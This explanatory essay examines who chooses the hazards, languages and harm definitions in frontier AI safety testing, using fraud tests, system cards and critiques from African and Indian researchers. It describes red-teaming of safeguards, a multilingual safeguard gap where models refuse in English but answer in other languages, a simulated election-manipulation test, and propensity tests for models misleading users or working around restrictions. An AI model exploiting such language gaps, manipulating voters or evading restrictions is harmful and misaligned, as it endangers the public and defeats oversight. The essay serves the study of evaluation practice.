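# Whose risk priorities shape the safety testing of frontier AI models

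## What a frontier evaluation suite is and who decides what goes into it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract, and with the right tools it can browse the web or operate a computer. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour before and after release. Government institutes, contractors and university researchers also run tests. An evaluation suite is the full set of tests that one of these groups runs on a model.

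No suite covers everything that could go wrong, so its makers choose which hazards to test for, which languages to test in, and which harm definition to use. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as help with a cyberattack. A harm definition is the rule for deciding which outputs or outcomes count as harmful. Most of the people who make these choices work in high-income countries and China, while people almost everywhere use the models.

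### What the tests look for

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The ones that get the most attention cover dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with a basic technical education make a known chemical or biological weapon. Testers often want to find the upper limit of these abilities, so they adjust prompts and settings until the model performs at its best (capability elicitation) and may switch off its safety filters.

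Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it misleads users or works around a restriction to finish a task. In a safeguard test, the tester poses as an attacker and tries to get past the model's refusals and the filters around it. People in the field call this red-teaming. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of ten government testing bodies, distinguishes between capability, propensity and safeguards in much the same way. Other tests cover social effects, such as political slant or the stereotyping of ethnic groups.

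All of these appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers weapons, hacking, deception, bias and the treatment of users at risk of suicide, and includes a chapter on the model's welfare.

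### Three layers of testing

Some tests in a system card are release-gating, meaning their results can delay, restrict or stop a model's release under the developer's own rules or the law. Developers reserve these tests for the dangers they consider gravest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high. For manipulation, however, the company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

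Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Concerns of this kind still restrict releases. The general public gets Fable 5.1, with extra filters on biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted users have direct access to Mythos 5.1.

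Developers also report many tests that a model doesn't have to pass before release. Anthropic leaves harms short of catastrophe to its Usage Policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, and to its research on social impacts. The company scores the model's answers to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and publishes the results. A weak score may well lead engineers to do more work on the model, but no threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy depends on these scores, so that policy doesn't require the company to hold the model back.

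The remaining layer is public benchmarks run by outsiders. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. *HarmProfile* (2026) surveys the field and finds that most safety benchmarks deal with toxic language, bias, refusal of harmful requests or dangerous capabilities. The people who write these benchmarks have no say over a model's release and usually get to test it only once it is on sale. The same questions can move between layers, because the layer depends on who runs the test and what follows from the score. Academics wrote the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, but Anthropic ran it for its system card, so that run belongs with the developer's reported tests.

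First-party evaluation is testing by the model's own developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else, even if the developer chooses and pays the tester. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its system card in-house.

### How a worry about fraud becomes a test

Online fraud is a useful hazard to follow through the process because it affects almost every country and testers have approached it in several ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists scams and fraud among the well-documented malicious uses of AI. One of the most fully described tests comes from the UK AI Security Institute. (An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI or develops methods for doing so, whatever its official name.) *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026)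 describes how the test was built.

The team chose fraud and cybercrime because incident reports suggested that criminals were increasingly misusing AI there. After mapping the stages of such crimes, it picked three cases to test: romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. It based this choice largely on British evidence. Romance fraud costs victims in the UK £106 million a year, and identity fraud makes up 59% of reported fraud cases there. Police and policy officials advised on the selection. This approach is natural for a British public body, but other testers start from different lists. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), a test in Chinese and English, covers ten types of scam, including fake rebates for online tasks, fake delivery agents and fake traders of video-game items.

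Developers apply a stricter test when deciding which hazards may hold back a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a risk a tracked category only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported. Fraud is plausible and measurable but hardly new, and it has no category of its own in OpenAI's governance framework or in Anthropic's thresholds. A model that stole money on its own initiative might come under OpenAI's "loss of control", which covers autonomous theft, but a model that advised a human swindler would not. OpenAI bases its list of risks on its own research and, where it sees fit, on advice from academics, industry bodies, the US government, the European Commission and other agencies.

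The testers also need a threat model, an account of who could suffer harm, from whom or what, and by which steps. Mai and colleagues treat the AI as a criminal's adviser. They used the UK's Fraud Act 2006 and records of past cases to divide a fraud into six stages: planning, research on the target, faking an identity, contact and deception, evading detection, and scaling up. Other tests give the model different roles. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tests whether a model will itself run an advance-fee scam on an online marketplace. In *FraudBench* (2026), the model works for a bank and has to deal with dishonest callers. Fraud-R1, a public benchmark that *FraudShield* (2026) reuses, measures whether a model can defend against phishing, fake job postings and similar tricks. A model could do well on one of these fraud tests and badly on another.

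With the threat model settled, Mai and colleagues wrote the tasks. Each scenario has 12 fixed prompts, two for each stage, and comes in versions for a criminal without technical skills, a criminal with them, and an organised group. In one set of prompts the user states the criminal purpose, and in a parallel set the user asks for the same information under a pretext, such as preparing a talk on security. The total is 216 prompts.

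Testers also choose which languages to use, even if they don't mention it. The British test varies the type of fraud, the criminal's skill and the stated purpose, but not the language, and the prompts quoted in the paper are in English. Anthropic tests single harmful requests in seven languages. Adding a low-resource language, one with little digital text or data for training and testing AI, takes more work because testers need native speakers to write or check the prompts and a grader that can read the answers.

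The scoring makes the definition of harm concrete. Mai and colleagues ran some 20,000 differently configured evaluations five times each, which left about 100,000 answers to mark, so they used an automated grader, an AI model that scores another model's answers. They developed two six-point scales with experts. On the actionability scale, a refusal scores 1, material ready for immediate use scores 4, and a tool that carries out tasks with minimal human direction scores 6. The other scale compares the information in an answer with what a web search would turn up, which the experts judged without running any searches. To choose the grader, the team compared two American models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1, with human scorers, and GPT-4.1 came closer. Its agreement with the humans on actionability was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 among the humans. NAAIMES cautions that automatic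 grading can lead testers to favour whatever is easy to score by machine.

A harm generally has to pass a severity threshold before it affects a model's release. The threshold is the amount of death, injury or economic loss above which a harm counts as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A year of British romance fraud costs a fraction of that sum and consists of many separate crimes. Fraud can therefore add up to very large losses without any one incident coming near the threshold. Legislators helped set this threshold, since OpenAI wrote its framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

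The British fraud test has no pass mark, so its results do not automatically affect a model's release. A developer may read the results and strengthen its safeguards, or a government may press it to do so.

### Who makes the tests, and where

Developers hold most of the power in this sequence. They write the release rules, run most of the tests those rules rely on, and control access to a model before it goes on sale. As of late 2026, nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese.

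Developers also bring in outside testers. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attack the cybersecurity safeguards, and Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on it. Gray Swan, another testing company, wrote its own tasks. METR, a research non-profit, examined the model's ability to automate AI research.

Governments work mainly through their institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, lists the members of the NAAIMES network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has one African member and none from Latin America or South Asia, and China is not a member. Its members have held joint exercises in which several institutes design and carry out a test of the same models. Access to unreleased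 models often depends on the developer's consent. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing arrangements with xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

University researchers write many of the public benchmarks, sometimes with the companies whose models the benchmarks test. ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, came from researchers at three American universities, a Max Planck institute in Germany, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

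*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of power over a test. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, model access, data and money that testing depends on. A group can have some design authority but no infrastructure authority. For example, it might write scam scenarios in its own language for another institute's exercise, while that institute chooses the scoring method and runs the models.

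### States without a frontier developer

A non-frontier state is a country in which no developer trains frontier models, whatever its income. Most countries fit this definition but have little else in common. Canada is rich, and its AI safety institute uses ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* to advise testers around the world on how to report their work. Singapore, also rich, has led joint exercises and run the models in them. Its institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues that a test should fit the setting in which people use a system. Kenya is a lower-middle-income country whose institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. The three countries' roles in testing do not neatly follow income, since Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Canada or Kenya running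 the models in a joint exercise.

All of them rely heavily on tests made elsewhere, and the most obvious reason is limited access to models. A developer decides who may examine a model before release, and whether they can look inside it or only send it questions. Adan and colleagues studied five African projects that measured model capabilities. None documented access to unreleased versions, so their evidence came after the release decisions. Money and computing power are also obstacles. Three of the five projects ran on expiring credits from technology providers.

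A state could try to set conditions by law, as California and the European Union have. A country with a small market and no frontier developer probably has less bargaining power.

New testers also start from what others have built. In its guide for third-party evaluators, NAAIMES expects newcomers to begin with automated tests and advises them to survey public benchmarks first. That is sensible for a small team, which may not have the police contacts or the months needed to write scam scenarios from scratch. But someone else chose the hazards, languages and harm definitions in those benchmarks.

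## Why the makers' setting might matter, and why it might not

A few countries make most of the tests, but that doesn't mean the tests miss anything important. A thermometer made in Germany works just as well in Ghana. There are serious arguments that AI safety tests don't transfer between countries as well as thermometers do, but also that it makes little difference who tests for the worst hazards.

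### The missing entry

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes a detailed case that setting matters. Several studies had found that automated red-teaming uncovers more weaknesses than human testers do, at lower cost, and some readers concluded that the humans were becoming dispensable. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, accepts the finding but not the conclusion. The argument runs roughly like this:

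1. The people who write a benchmark decide which harms, attacks and settings it covers, and their choices reflect what they know. For the standard benchmarks, that means the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions.
2. A test built from a list of harms rarely turns up a harm that is not on the list.
3. Automated attackers search the listed categories more thoroughly, but they do not work out that a category is missing. Noticing a gap usually takes familiarity with a place where the harm occurs.
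4. So better automation cannot make up for an incomplete list. Testers from other settings have to extend the list, and automation can then search the longer one.

If a list covers six in ten of the harms that a model causes in use, even a perfect search of that list will miss the other four. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who use the model.

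The claim that lists reflect their makers is easy to accept, given how much British evidence shaped the British fraud test. The claim about automation is more open to doubt, because it describes an attacker working through a given list. A tester could instead ask a capable model to propose additions, and a model trained on Indian news reports might well suggest good ones. Researchers would have to test whether its suggestions match those of people who live with the frauds.

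### Precedents from banking and medicine

Gaikwad's first precedent is bank fraud. The designers of cash-machine security expected criminals to attack the encryption. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson surveyed how criminals had actually robbed the machines, and found that most frauds came from badly implemented systems and poor management. Bank staff, for example, stole cards and PINs. He concluded that "the threat model was completely wrong". Companies had brought in their cryptographers from government, and these cryptographers assumed that an attacker would have the skills of a signals intelligence agency.

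Gaikwad takes this as evidence that outsiders see what insiders miss. But Anderson was hardly an outsider, as he had designed cryptographic equipment for the financial sector in the 1980s. His access to victims set him apart. Hundreds of customers who were suing British banks had hired him as an expert. The banks routinely told people who disputed a withdrawal that they were lying or mistaken, and nobody kept central records of complaints. The banks also argued that a computer fault would produce disputed withdrawals at random around the country, so the clusters near customers' homes had to be the customers' own fault. But theft by staff at the local branch produces the same clusters. Banks in the United States had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating, and Anderson thought this rule had helped to promote better security. His account suggests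 that contact with victims may matter more than whether a tester is an insider or an outsider.

Gaikwad's other example from cryptography fits the argument better. Researchers with different backgrounds found that they could recover a secret key by measuring how long a device took or how much current it drew, or break a system by provoking hardware errors. Decades of improvement in automated code-breaking had not led to either kind of attack.

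The drug-trial precedent is looser. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended excluding women who could become pregnant from the earliest trials of new drugs. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary--Gender Studies in Product Development*, the agency wanted to protect fetuses after disasters such as thalidomide, and it exempted women with life-threatening diseases. It excluded women knowingly rather than by oversight. Critics argued that the policy also discouraged including women in later trials. The FDA reversed it in 1993, but according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women*, a review of some 4,000 subsequent trials found that about a quarter still excluded women of childbearing age.

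The closest parallel is the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light passing through it. Gaikwad writes that calibration relied mostly on light-skinned subjects. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, Sjoding and colleagues found in 2020 that 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had dangerously low oxygen while the device showed 92 to 96%. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five home devices on 903 intensive-care patients in England. Reporting only the average error would have made the problem look minor, because readings averaged just 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin. But when a patient's oxygen was truly at or below 92%, the chance of a reassuring reading above 94% was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher for patients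 with darker skin, depending on the device.

This problem, too, was noticed early. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* dates the first report to 2005, while researchers cited in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* put it nearly 40 years ago. Yet in January 2025 the FDA was still consulting on draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which asked manufacturers to test at least 150 people across three skin-tone groups, as Healthcare Dive reported. Noticing a gap changes little until someone with authority over the design acts on it. In *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, a Lancet Global Health commission makes the related point that some standards ignore conditions in poorer countries because those countries are under-represented in the bodies that write them.

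Gaikwad chose these precedents because something went wrong in them. Tests that transferred without trouble attract little attention, so the examples show that this kind of failure happens but not how often.

### Whether a result carries over

A test that lists every harm can still mislead people in another place. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe a "portability trap", in which a tool designed for one social context may be inaccurate or harmful in another. Programmers learn to value code that they can reuse anywhere, but a tool for predicting which defendants will miss a court date depends on how judges use its scores. Even two courts in the same country may differ too much for the tool to transfer. Their paper is about fairness in machine learning, and *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) extends the idea to AI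 safety.

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which a result carries over from testing to use. Let X be the features of a case that matter to the outcome, and T a summary of what the model does. If T depends on X in the same way in testing and in use, and X has the same distribution in both, then any loss that compares T with a fixed function of X has the same average in both.

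The paper's condition helps separate the ways a safety test could mislead abroad, although the paper is not about countries. A model may refuse a request in English and answer the same request in Yoruba, so that T changes while X stays the same. The requests may also differ, because swindlers in one country favour romance scams and those in another favour fake job offers. A model may also behave identically in two places but do more damage in one of them, for instance if a wrong dosage reaches a patient who has no pharmacist to catch the error. The theorem does not cover this last case, because it uses the same measure of loss in both places.

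*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes such differences as common. Auditors in rich countries can only partly rely on good data, benchmarks in the right language and a working regulator, while auditors in poorer countries mostly cannot rely on these at all.

### The argument from shared hazards

The opposing view starts from the hazards that hold back releases, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. In its strongest form, it goes like this:

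1. These hazards cross borders. A pathogen or a self-spreading computer virus can harm people far from where it started, and so can a model that has escaped its operators' control.
2. Whether a model has the dangerous ability does not depend on the country. Instructions for growing a pathogen work in Lima if they work in London.
3. Testing for such abilities takes early access to the model, a lot of computing power and rare expertise. Few institutions have all of these.
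4. Testing effort is scarce, so it should go where it prevents the most expected harm. A small chance of millions of deaths can outweigh a great many small losses.
5. Every country therefore gains when the best-equipped institutions test for these hazards first, even a country with no say in the tests.

This answers the six-in-ten example well, because the four harms missing from the list may be real and still account for a small share of total expected harm. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) also describes the risks of frontier models as universal, but their expected effects as unequal.

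The argument works better for capability tests than for safeguard tests. If a model refuses to help with a pathogen in English but agrees in Swahili, anyone with a translation tool can use the gap, and the pathogen would spread beyond Swahili-speaking regions. Gaikwad's own small experiment found unsafe answers in five other languages and none in English. The instruction to put the worst outcomes first also needs care, because it requires estimates of very uncertain probabilities. The value of an additional test depends on how much it would reduce the risk, so the first safeguard test in a widely spoken but neglected language may well be worth more than another one in English.

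Supporters of shared tests can add that such tests keep results comparable. If every country wrote its own, nobody could tell whether one model was safer than another or whether the tests differed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued similarly in Geneva in July 2026 that safety travels with the technology when countries align their testing. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, replies that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. But testers could add local tests to a common core and still have comparable results from the core.

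Incident reports can also fill gaps. Users run into a harm after release, someone reports it, and the developer fixes the model. Gaikwad accepts that this helps but argues that it depends on who can report, in which language and to whom, and that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Anderson's example of the banks shows how badly reporting can fail when an institution treats complaints as lies. Repair after release also comes too late for a catastrophe. It suits harms that people can recover from, which is a reason to save scarce pre-release testing for harms that they can't recover from, provided that developers receive the reports and take them seriously.

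### Why poorer countries have a stake in frontier risks

Catastrophic risks from AI concern poorer countries as well as rich ones. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) gives six reasons for poorer countries to worry about systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work. Such systems could take away the advantage of cheap labour, make armed conflict deadlier, entrench authoritarian rule, manipulate people on a new scale and deepen the dominance of Western culture. They could also cause mass death if their goals diverged from human values.

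Several of these dangers are worse where institutions are weak. Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020. Foreign powers accused of sending drones to the warring sides in Sudan could later send AI weapons. Future models might also guide unskilled people through making new bioweapons, which armed groups could use. Courts and privacy laws often offer little protection against AI surveillance. Governments would struggle to keep a dangerous model out, since users can get around blocks and the data centres may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues therefore urge these countries to influence development now.

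These are forecasts, but they give poorer countries a direct interest in strict testing by frontier developers. They also suggest that threat models for AI in armed conflict would be better if people who know the conflicts helped build them. An earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), argues that such countries could help determine whether a catastrophe happens. Some may host the data centres that train advanced models or supply the workers who rate model answers during training, and some have developers who could modify openly released models.

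### Harms the agenda may not see

Orembo, who works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, calls the frontier hazards legitimate concerns but thinks the agenda is too narrow. She distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how it interacts with institutions and people. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, automated welfare with no right of appeal, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. A model could pass every frontier evaluation and still contribute to all of these. She argues that many safety measures presuppose working courts, regulators and a free press.

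Introducing commentaries from Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, Okolo (2025) argues in *A new writing series* that the field favours speculative dangers over present harms. This criticism is weaker for hacking, because developers already restrict models over their current hacking abilities. Segun and colleagues worry that attention to technical safety will crowd out attention to social and economic effects, to which African countries are more exposed.

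One reply, based on Orembo's own distinction, is that much of this concerns deployment rules more than model tests. If a lender's system rejects people without formal pay records, a financial regulator or a court can intervene. Testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge would not reveal the problem, and the lender may not be using a frontier model. On this view, a government would gain more from appeal rights and purchasing rules than from changes to a developer's evaluation suite.

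I find the reply convincing for credit and welfare, but not for translation.

Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's example of machines that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". That error is in the model's output, so a tester who spoke the language could have found it before release. Deployment rules also depend on tests, since a regulator can't sensibly approve a medical translator without evidence that it works in the local language. *Whose Facts Count* (2026) urges governments to require a culturally responsive audit before they approve an AI system for multilingual settings.

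### What would count for or against each view

Gaikwad names three results that would count against the missing-entry argument:

- An automated attacker restricted to an English-centred list finds harms specific to non-Western settings as often as testers from those settings do. Automation could then close the gap by itself.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turn out to be spread randomly across languages and jurisdictions. The omissions would then have no pattern that reflects the makers.
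- Incident reporting shows no skew by language or access, and developers absorb reports of non-English harms as quickly as English ones. Repair after release could then fill the gaps.

Gaikwad offers the six-language experiment as a first test of the second condition. But the experiment used translations of harms already on a list, so it provides evidence about whether safeguards carry over to other languages, not about whether the list is missing categories. A fairer test of the first condition would also let the automated system propose new categories.

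If the shared-hazard argument is right, local testers should mostly rediscover what central suites have already shown about weapons, hacking and loss of control. The argument would be weaker if they kept finding new, serious failures in those areas, such as safeguards against biological misuse that fail in a neglected language. Agreement between institutes in different countries would support the argument less than it seems to, because new testers often start from existing benchmarks.

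Researchers could test the reply about deployment rules by comparing the same model in two countries. If its answers are equally good in both but people in one country still come to more harm, the remedy is mainly to change how institutions use the model. If the answers are worse in one country, a test before release could have found the problem.

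## Published evidence on the hazards and languages that are tested

Developers, regulators and government institutes publish a good deal about what they test for. Their lists of the gravest hazards look much the same in the United States, Europe and China. Language coverage is far less even. Anthropic tested one recent model's general knowledge in 42 languages but its response to harmful requests in seven. Published tests for weapons and hacking are mostly in English.

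### Hazards that can hold back a release

Anthropic has two sets of rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and it adds hacking and manipulation to the hazards in the policy. Anthropic reports tests under both in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Each hazard has levels defined by what a model must be able to do. For weapons, a model reaches the higher level if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new agent. For hacking, a Tier 1 model gives useful help with known attack methods but still needs people to carry out a large operation, while a Tier 2 model runs whole operations alone and develops new methods. For manipulation, a Tier 1 model automates more than half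 of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several skilled groups. A Tier 2 model runs the campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can win people's trust and change their beliefs without their noticing.

To test for manipulation, Anthropic put a version of the model without its usual refusals into a simulated set of social media platforms with account bans and rate limits. The model had to reduce turnout for a candidate in one scenario and find and inflame divisions in a population in the other. It scored in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and models had probably reached the ceiling of the test.

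The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories always to assess the same four hazards named in OpenAI's governance framework (weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control). Signatories also have to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and automated machine-learning research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025, which covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control.

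The American, European and Chinese lists share four broad hazards and differ mostly in the details. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set a separate threshold for automated research. OpenAI and the European code include nuclear and radiological weapons, whereas Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones.

China also has a compulsory test, which the other lists do not include. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public test it against 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. The others include discrimination and violations of commercial law. This is the clearest case of national context shaping which risks can hold back a release, although China's list of catastrophic risks is similar to American and European ones.

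The agreement on catastrophic risks gives some support to the argument from shared hazards, but less than it would if the lists had been developed independently. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote frameworks to comply with the European code, and the companies took part in consultations while experts drafted it. People in different places probably reached the same conclusion partly because it is correct and partly because they read each other's documents.

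Crossing a threshold doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model after strengthening its protections. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), safeguards on cybersecurity and biology again separate the public version of the newest model from the restricted one. Anthropic also lists manipulation as a hazard, but it doesn't separate the two versions.

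Government institutes can test for a wider range of hazards because their lists don't determine whether a model is released. The British institute's 2025 research agenda covers hacking, dual-use science, autonomous systems, influence over people, the resilience of society and criminal misuse, the category that includes the romance-scam and identity-theft tests.

### Social harms in the developers' reports

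Most social harms fall outside the release rules, so developers and outsiders choose whether to test for them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count so far, covering 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers, and 20 from both.

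The team looked for seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental effects, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each source from 0 to 3 in each category. For bias, a source scored 0 if it never mentioned the subject, 1 if it merely stated that the company checks for it, 2 if it gave a concrete benchmark result, and 3 if it also explained the method well enough to make sense of the result. Two people independently scored a subset of 390 items to check how far they agreed.

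First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party sources 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the team built the sample. It found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each kind of impact, and a paper found by searching for bias evaluations will almost always contain one. It included developers' reports because a model had come out, so every missing topic lowered their average. The low first-party score is therefore more informative than the size of the gap. The scores measure how fully a source reports a test, not how good the test was.

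The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, when the sample had four models, to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, when it had eleven. Reuel and colleagues also found a decline in reporting on bias. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest. The decline for bias is less certain, because the quarterly average fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but then rose to 1.09 in the third. Each of these quarters had between 11 and 22 models, so the average depends a lot on which companies released one.

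The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. The same person attributed the low priority of bias partly to the political climate: "it's something we downplay". Another interviewee thought companies had stopped reporting environmental costs to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content got the most attention across both kinds of source, and one interviewee linked this to corporate customers, who fear embarrassment from toxic output more than unequal performance. Other gaps exist because nobody has good methods for measuring certain impacts. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered the work of data labellers and moderators, many of whom live in poorer countries. Outsiders can't fill this gap without information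 from the companies.

These reasons have more to do with customers, regulators and politics than with the nationality of the people writing the tests. Similarly, a developer's location is not much help in predicting how thoroughly it reports on social harms, because differences between regions were modest and inconsistent. Among the larger American companies, average detail ranged from 0.51 for Anthropic to 1.30 for Google. China's DeepSeek scored 0.77, close to OpenAI's 0.74. Z.ai, also Chinese, scored 0.29, and France's Mistral scored 0.32.

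But a score for detail does not show whose stereotypes a test covers. Two developers could both earn a 3 for bias, one with a test of American racial stereotypes and the other with a test of Indian caste prejudice. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic still runs, focuses on prejudices found in English-speaking American society. Mythos 5.1 scored 100% on its ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, but that result shows little about how the model treats Kenyan ethnic groups. Safety advice can also be specific to one country. Anthropic instructs the model on claude.ai to refer users who show signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, an American charity.

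Using an American yardstick does not always matter in this way. For a biology test that involves modelling and designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning and biology. RNA behaves the same everywhere, so equally skilled people from Seoul or São Paulo would probably have been just as good a comparison.

Third-party testing was also uneven across models, with American models in the sample tested most, followed by Chinese ones. Reuel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' popularity. Their search also favoured well-known models, and they had little success recruiting interviewees outside Europe and North America. A government that adopts a smaller model from another region may find few independent tests of it in any language.

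### Languages in the system cards

Anthropic tests harmful requests in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. These include some of the world's most widely spoken languages, and many of their speakers live outside rich countries. But the list omits Spanish and Portuguese, the main languages of Latin America, as well as Bengali, Indonesian and Swahili. Many Africans speak Arabic, French or English, but the list includes no language native to sub-Saharan Africa.

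The company tests single prompts in these languages, using both harmful requests and sensitive but legitimate ones, which show whether the model refuses too readily. The tests for child safety, self-harm and eating disorders also combine results from several languages. The card lists no language for the longer conversations, in which a simulated user tries to steer the model step by step towards something harmful. These conversations can expose weaknesses that single prompts miss. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model without its claude.ai instructions responded appropriately 60% of the time, although it gave harmless answers to more than 99% of single prompts on the subject.

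Anthropic reports a single score for all seven languages together. Without the claude.ai instructions, 94.67% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless. A combined score could hide a large weakness in one language. If a model gave harmless answers to 97% of prompts in six languages and 80% in the seventh, with the same number of prompts in each, its overall score would be 94.6%. Nothing in the card suggests that this happened, but a reader in a Hindi-speaking state has no way to check.

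The card's tests of general ability cover many more languages than its harmful-request tests. Global MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on it. The model averaged 93.0% on another test, which has questions about Indian culture and other subjects in ten Indian languages and English. The company can therefore obtain and run tests in languages that its harmful-request tests leave out. Knowledge tests are easier to extend to new languages because a computer can mark multiple-choice answers without understanding them, while a grader has to read a free-form answer to judge whether it would help a criminal. This explains some of the difference between 42 languages and seven, but it hardly explains why the harmful-request tests don't include Spanish.

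Anthropic's newest card, from November 2026, keeps much the same sequence of tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card, outlines chapters on biological threats, autonomy, hacking, harmful requests, misuse of agents and alignment. The biology chapter includes a planning exercise with human teams. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Exercises like this need specialist participants and expert graders, so repeating one in a second language costs far more than translating a list of questions.

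### Weapons and hacking tests outside English

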